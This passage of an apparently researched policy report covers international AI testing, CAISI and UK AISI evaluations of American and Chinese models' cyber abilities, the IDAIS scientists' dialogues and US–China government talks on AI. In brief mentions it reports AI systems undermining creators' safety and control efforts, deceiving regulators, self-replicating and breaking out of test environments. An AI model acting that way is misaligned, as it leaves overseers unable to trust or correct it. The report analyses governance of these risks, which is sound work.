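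The members have also tested models together. In a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and a second exercise compared how models behave in ten languages. The third, described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents on tasks covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it. Its aim was to improve the testers' methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe. The Geneva seismologists' trials had a similar aim, but unlike this exercise they included rival states.

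Britain and the United States have gone further than the rest. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year they had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Testers in this small group exchange methods (the second level) and produce some comparable results (the third). The guidance is public, so Chinese testers can use it too, but they had no say in writing it.

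### How test conditions shaped the Zero Energy result

On UK AISI's Zero Energy range, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. A few different testing choices would have changed this seemingly clear result.

The time limit can change a test's result. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If a second institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure in at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least six of its twelve. That institute would have found a large difference in success rates where UK AISI found none. Limits may also partly explain the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, in UK AISI's view, the model might have succeeded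 with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Other conditions made the task easier or harder than a real attack, and they do not all point the same way.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Higher than with the public version |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | Higher |
| No security team was watching | Higher than against a defended network |
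| The models had no internet access | Probably lower |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

The setup error matters most, because of how OpenAI defines its highest danger level. A model can reach this "Critical" threshold by planning and carrying out new attacks from end to end on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. UK AISI thinks the runs support that rating. But the models started as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network, though without passwords, so a sceptic could object that the first stage of the attack was missing. UK AISI's next version will have separate starting points outside and inside the network. UK AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than the test showed.

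The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks, mainly finding flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the hardest group. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Both testers found that the newer model was much better, but a minister who read only Irregular's report would think it still often failed, while one who read only UK AISI's might think it could break into anything.

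### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already tests Chinese models without any agreement with China. It can do this because leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so anyone with enough computing power can use the models. CAISI, a US government center, has evaluated several DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

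The first report, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the Chinese models behind on almost every benchmark. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. His framing made it easy for Chinese readers to dismiss the report as propaganda, whatever its quality.

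The later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, deserves to be taken seriously. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking, and combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

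A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale where every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier.

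By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only about two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are useful because a developer can tune a model to public ones, even by accident, but nobody in China can check a test that CAISI keeps private.

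To make the comparison fair, CAISI committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors. On that benchmark, an American government tester and a Chinese company got matching results without any agreement between their governments. A Chinese critic could still object that CAISI gave every model the same general-purpose agent software, which might suit some models better than others. CAISI also warns that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets.

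Even allies have produced different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind frontier models. UK AISI found that it and GLM-5.2 matched frontier models released four to seven months before them. UK AISI looked only at cyber abilities, while CAISI combined five fields, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But governments that plan around the Chinese lag would plan differently for four months than for eight.

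In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a weakly defended company, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The institutes called the results preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

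The safeguards differed too. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Chinese institutes also test American models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory included several in a 2025 risk analysis, but they have to use the public versions, with the safeguards on. They therefore could not repeat this comparison, and their scores for these models' dangerous abilities will tend to be too low. They can't tell by how much unless an American company or the US government helps them.

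## What have unofficial dialogues among scientists produced on AI safety?

When Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits on AI in 2024, they compared their effort to the Cold War cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. The best-known unofficial part of that cooperation was the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries first met in July 1957. The group included Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist. The organisers invited people individually and kept the discussions private. Participants circulated papers beforehand, split into working groups, and could tell their governments afterwards what they had heard.

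At least one idea from a Pugwash meeting quickly reached a head of government. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants in London proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that could monitor nuclear tests without resident foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The two governments failed to agree on the number of on-site inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so nobody installed the boxes.

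From 1964, American scientists argued at the Pugwash conferences that missile defences would speed up the arms race, an idea that many Soviet participants at first found absurd. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists' contacts part of the credit. He argues that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders but could change policy quickly if they did, while American leaders were easier to reach but lasting change was harder to achieve. However, American officials also made the same case directly to the Soviet government, and both governments doubted that the defences would work. Pugwash probably prepared Soviet experts for the argument, but it is hard to show that the treaty depended on it.

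On AI safety, unofficial dialogues have so far produced plenty of agreed texts, little joint technical work and few demonstrable changes in government policy.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main series of unofficial dialogues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an account published by its partner FAR.AI. Each meeting has ended with a signed statement.

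| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Independent audits, and proof before deployment that a model will not cross "red lines" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Which abilities to rule out | Tests for each red line before models come close to it |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for emergencies | Early-warning thresholds, audits, and national rules that other states can recognise |
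| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Rigorous evaluation before release and monitoring before and after it |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | National testing bodies, and a legal duty to test the most capable models |

Nineteen people signed the first statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in full. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of ability, track AI incidents and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, but they did not define the red lines.

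The IDAIS meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these things. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

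The signatories agreed on these lines, but the wording is too vague to test models against. The cyberattack line applies to any model able to cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the signatories specified neither an amount nor a test. GPT-6 Astra has arguably crossed that line, since it compromised UK AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. A sceptic could object that nobody was defending the network. The signatories foresaw this problem and asked for working tests before models approached the lines, but no government had adopted the lines by the time such models arrived.

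At Venice, the scientists moved from listing forbidden abilities to proposing procedures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines, that would trigger stricter checks. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted incident reporting, and they asked states to make their national frameworks comparable and to recognise one another's. These two requests to states come close to the third and fourth of the five levels, comparable results and acceptance of each other's results.

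The signatories in Shanghai wrote that some current AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The list of names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models in China, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, but nobody from CAISI or any other US agency.

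The London meeting shifted its focus to criminals and terrorists, whom Washington and Beijing both fear. Its signatories mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. They predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the full text, which calls for thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

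The London proposals call for less international coordination than the earlier ones. In Beijing, the scientists proposed an international audit of each country's rules, and in Shanghai they proposed an international body to coordinate standards. In London, they asked the leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity and to share signs of cyber threats across borders. Governments are more likely to accept the London proposals, but these would not help make American and Chinese tests comparable.

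### Research priorities and a shared review of the evidence

Two other projects have more government involvement. In 2025, Singapore gathered researchers to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) describes the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important technical topics. It sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. Contributors came from Tsinghua University and Google DeepMind, among many others, and included Rumman Chowdhury, the former US science envoy for AI.

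A second meeting followed in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei, Fudan University and CAICT as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers can agree on priorities more easily than on red lines, because a list of open problems does not require anyone to stop doing anything.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments requested it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the experts writing it had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Yao and Zhang both took part.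 The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* notes that it also makes no specific policy recommendations.

This restraint probably helps rival states support the report. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition in 2026, while China, Britain and the EU backed it, according to Equitable Futures' commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

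### Dialogues between American and Chinese experts

Smaller dialogues focus on the United States and China. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes Track 2 meetings, according to Singer and Munga's (2026) page introducing the international report.

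In July 2025, research centres at Carnegie, Oxford and Tsinghua and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly but leaves outsiders knowing little more than the workshop's title and hosts.

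The circle of Chinese participants is fairly small. Yao signed at least four of the five IDAIS statements and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, also signed the biosecurity statement, and both have signed IDAIS statements. Agreement among the same people at each meeting is weak evidence of the views of other Chinese scientists or of the officials who have never attended.

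*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends including more scientists and industry specialists in these meetings, because they can identify technical problems and solutions. It also recommends that the American national laboratories help run the talks. Camp and Bachman work at one of them, the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, which would gain from this but has long experience of monitoring arms agreements.

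### Little work done together

Joint technical work is much rarer than joint statements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is an Oxford paper that Tse co-wrote. The international report and the Singapore documents also required people from rival countries to agree on technical wording. In March 2026 the head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Yao's college for a joint seminar (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

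These results are all writing and discussion. There seems to be no published case of an American and a Chinese team, brought together by one of these dialogues, running the same safety test on the same model and comparing the scores. In 1986, by contrast, the American environmental group NRDC had instruments running in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing its agreement with the Soviet academy. IDAIS is three years old, and testing a published AI model would require no visas or drilling.

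### Have the dialogues changed what governments do?

The scientists have reached senior people, especially in China. Before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Chinese officials published accounts of both meetings, but Concordia AI notes that the accounts do not show which specific risks came up.

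Accounts of how officials responded to such meetings come mainly from the scientists. After the 2024 Beijing dialogue, the organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. DIGITIMES reported that Hinton has said many Chinese officials understand the existential risks better than American officials do. Both accounts may be right, but officials hosting a meeting can express enthusiasm out of politeness.

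The dates are a better check, and they suggest that the scientists did not introduce China's leaders to the subject. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's UN ambassador called for testing AI throughout its life cycle and for humans to be able to "press the stop button". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech among similar statements. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, has an interest in showing that China would cooperate, but the quotations come from official statements.

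A later Chinese document, the action plan released at the 2025 Shanghai conference, is closer to what the scientists had asked for. It proposed shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing" and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The Shanghai dialogue can hardly have been the source, because it ended only the day before the conference opened. The Venice signatories had called for mutual recognition ten months earlier, and some of them advise the Chinese government. They could plausibly have influenced the plan, but no published record shows that they did. The plan names no agency to carry it out.

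China's president, Xi Jinping, has since adopted similar language. At the 2026 conference he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. The conference chair's statement calls for risk warning and emergency response systems (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). Xi may have drawn on the dialogues or on his own advisers. The engineer Zheng Nanning, who does not appear among the IDAIS signatories, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and three months later warned in public that self-improving AI could escape human control.

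The most convincing evidence that these dialogues had an effect comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Four months after the Beijing statement, its director suggested setting "yellow lines" as warnings and red lines as limits for AI. In 2025 the laboratory built this idea into its framework for extreme risks, including deception and self-replication, and checked 18 leading models against it. Four of the five Beijing red lines have close equivalents in the framework, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But Western companies were publishing similar frameworks at the time, so the laboratory may have borrowed from them instead.

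The evidence is even weaker on the American side. President Trump's order on testing AI for cyber abilities came six weeks after the London meeting, but it ruled out compulsory licensing, whereas the scientists wanted a legal duty to test. American officials could also see from their own tests that spring how fast the models were improving.

### The case for dialogue, and the objections

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) makes the fullest argument for these meetings and is also a manual for running them. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and published on the same day as the first IDAIS statement. Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the paper is partly an organiser's view of his own work, though it discusses at length what could go wrong.

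Guest and colleagues expect dialogues to spread concern about AI risks and to prepare the ground for formal cooperation. They also note that Americans may skip a safety measure because they assume the Chinese would not match it, while the Chinese assume the same about them. Dialogues could help, because if experts from both countries say publicly that they are worried, each side has less reason to make that assumption. They suggest holding the meetings in neutral locations such as Singapore, including participants from third countries, and jointly writing a glossary of AI safety terms. The glossary would be a direct step towards the first of the five levels, shared terms.

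Critics object that the participants can't commit anyone to anything, which is by design. Their ideas can still reach a leader who is looking for one, as the black boxes did in 1962. But Soviet scientists had a route to Khrushchev, and he wanted a way out of a deadlocked negotiation. Yao and Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, have contacts in China and are prominent in CnAISDA. It is harder to name an American signatory with similar influence on the current White House.

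Another objection is that Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Guest and colleagues largely accept this. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives state funding and whose leaders have signed IDAIS statements. Fu Ying, another regular signatory, is a former vice foreign minister. Citing the historian Fabian Lüscher, Guest and colleagues point out that Soviet participants at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were. Such ties make participants better messengers, but they also make a Chinese signature on a red line weaker evidence that scientists reached the same view independently. The signature may still show what Beijing is willing to have said in public, which is useful to know.

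The fear of leaks is the hardest to address for testing. Guest and colleagues worry that participants could pass on ideas for building more powerful models, and that employers who expect this will stop their staff from attending. They advise organisers to bar technical specifics and keep to conceptual questions. Hinton proposes that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Both approaches would reduce the danger, but anyone comparing two tests needs to know the prompts, tools and budgets, which are the kind of specifics that cautious organisers would exclude. This may partly explain why the dialogues have produced many principles but few experiments.

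Finally, talking could become a substitute for acting. The Beijing signatories repeated the previous year's call for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and by 2026 the London signatories were complaining that AI abilities were outpacing the world's preparations. But no government appears to have dropped a measure because scientists were already discussing it, and the meetings cost little. It is fairer to judge them by whether they add anything to an ordinary petition. In October 2026, 420 scientists asked for an international body to record cases in which AI models break out of their test environments, in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They did not need a dialogue to agree on that. A meeting between rivals is worthwhile when participants learn something about the other side that they could not have read, and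 most of what they learn this way stays confidential.

### Where this leaves the five levels

The dialogues have proposed shared terms, the first level, but rival governments have not adopted them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of red lines and warning thresholds comes closest to adoption, but no American testing body has adopted the same definitions. The International AI Safety Report gives officials in about thirty countries a common description of the risks. If the United States returned to it, the report might do more for shared vocabulary than any signed statement.

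At the second level, exchanged methods, CAICT and Anthropic staff have taken part in the same discussions in Singapore, but no published source shows that they exchanged tasks or scoring rules. The dialogues have produced no comparable results and no acceptance of each other's results. At the fifth level, a duty to test or notify, the scientists asked for incident reporting two years before the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for it. The public record does not yet show whether anyone in either government took notice of the scientists' request.

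## What have the official US–China talks on AI agreed?

The United States and China seem to have held two formal government dialogues on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at summits. The people at these meetings can commit their governments, unlike the scientists in the unofficial dialogues. So far the two governments have agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

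### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials called the discussions "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides wanted to continue, but no second round took place before Biden left office.

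The usual explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion then drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation to the talks, but Geopolitechs also lists the ministries for science and industry and the internet regulator among the participants. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's "misuse" of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls on AI chips. Both complaints were political, so technical experts could not have settled them.

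In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, attributes this statement to the Geneva meeting six months earlier, but it could have had other origins.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither promise depended on the other. Each government already had reasons to keep humans in control, so officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The statement gives neither side a way to check on the other, but it is the clearest case so far of the two governments agreeing on something AI should not do.

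### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Formal talks then stopped for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could strengthen their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

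President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the plan in television interviews.

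Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Trump, however, said he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

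Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. On 19–20 September, he and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

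### Two texts and two names for AI

The two governments published separate lists of results from Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The American list was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list appeared the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

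| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

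The passages are so similar, apart from the name of the technology, that officials must have negotiated the wording. It is therefore safe to treat the dialogue and the channel as agreed. But agreeing to exchange "views" does not commit anyone to changing a test or even describing one. The texts also commit the governments to setting up a channel, but not to using it when something goes wrong.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi still referred to artificial intelligence.

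The difference may not matter much, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve the term for systems that far exceed human ability, so an official who did not want to report an accident with a less capable model could argue that it was not a "super intelligence incident". Shared terms are the first of the five levels of agreement, and the two governments have not yet agreed on a name for the technology or a definition of a serious incident.

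### Did the November exchange take place?

In October the two sides were reportedly discussing whether AI cooperation could be an outcome of the next summit, in Shenzhen (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he planned to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

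This is the closest any public statement comes to promising the second level, exchanged methods, but it was a forecast from only one of the two governments. Phoenix TV (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, told Chinese readers that Bessent hoped to exchange norms for testing large models, but omitted the words "before their release". In Phoenix TV's account, Xie Feng, who spoke at the same event, called for more cooperation on trade, science and culture but did not mention testing.

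A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Neither government appears to have confirmed a separate session on AI, there or elsewhere that month. They do announce smaller meetings. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry disclosed a video meeting of the new Board of Trade on 13 November.

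Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, or the session may have been delayed. As of early December, no public evidence shows which of these happened.

Two claims about the results of Shenzhen go further than the September texts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Nobody seems to have said publicly what these are, and Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. BigGo Finance is also a weak source for an agreement of this importance. It reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but two days later Reuters treated the truce's future as undecided.

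Bessent made the other claim on the American business channel CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first version of the rule but not the second. No Chinese statement confirming either version seems to be public.

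The official talks have therefore not reached any of the five levels. They have produced a prediction that the two countries will exchange methods, and a promise to build the channel that a duty to notify would require. Neither government has publicly proposed making test results comparable or accepting the other's results.

### Why finance officials lead the talks

The biggest change since 2024 is in who runs the talks.

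| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry's department for North America | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | A round of trade consultations |
| Science ministry | China's took part | No public sign of either side's |

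Beijing apparently considered someone more senior. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's highest body. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported the same month that Bessent would lead for the United States.

One advantage of the new arrangement is that Bessent and He negotiate regularly and report to their presidents, so they can get a quick decision on an idea that would take months to rise through a science ministry. Another is that the trade consultations had already continued through seven rounds, while the diplomats' 2024 dialogue ended after one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

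No public statement about the talks, though, gives a role to the organizations that know AI testing. The Treasury cannot explain how an American team chose a token budget or scored a crashed run, so Bessent would need to bring in CAISI or the security agencies that run the classified tests. He Lifeng would need to bring in the institutes behind CnAISDA.

CAISI would be in an odd position even if it were invited, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which tightened controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese testers who compared methods with CAISI would be working with a department that was trying to limit their country's computing power.

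Science attachés have lost influence too, because American science officers in Beijing work for the State Department, which helped lead the 2024 talks but does not lead the current ones. Attachés could still find the right people in Chinese institutes and arrange visits, but only if the Treasury asked them to. China's science ministry took part in Geneva, which at least gave it a chance to discuss technical cooperation.

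Bessent and He could fix this while still leading the talks by setting up a technical group under them to compare a few definitions and test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend delegations that combine senior officials with experts. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom they quote, similarly argues that political authority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise into the room".

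### Chips, copying and global rules

The chip controls of 16 November also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent defended the controls after the summit and said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

US export controls on chips are a problem for the dialogue because Chinese officials see them as part of the same subject. Chinese officials raised the controls in Geneva and could do so again whenever American officials ask about safety tests. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, as does Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tougher controls. Beijing would find this separation harder to accept than Americans would, because it would have to stop raising its main complaint.

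Another dispute concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

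The dispute could make testing harder. Evaluators send a model thousands of prompts and record the answers. Companies that distil a model do much the same, then train their own model on those answers. An American developer that sees heavy automated use from China may not be able to tell evaluation from distillation. It could block or suspect Chinese institutes that are doing ordinary safety tests on its models through public access.

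The two governments also disagree about what the talks are for. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang Yi asks the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". The Trump administration opposes global rules. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI governance. A year later, when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

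The disagreement predates this administration. Geopolitechs notes that in 2024 Biden's officials also avoided words like "rules" and "standards" and did not endorse China's wish to give the United Nations the central role. Bessent's phrase "best practices" may help, because each government can describe what it does without accepting a rule.

American agreements with other countries add to the friction. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American deal with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to dividing the field by ideology and to "closed and exclusive" small groups, according to China News Service (2026).

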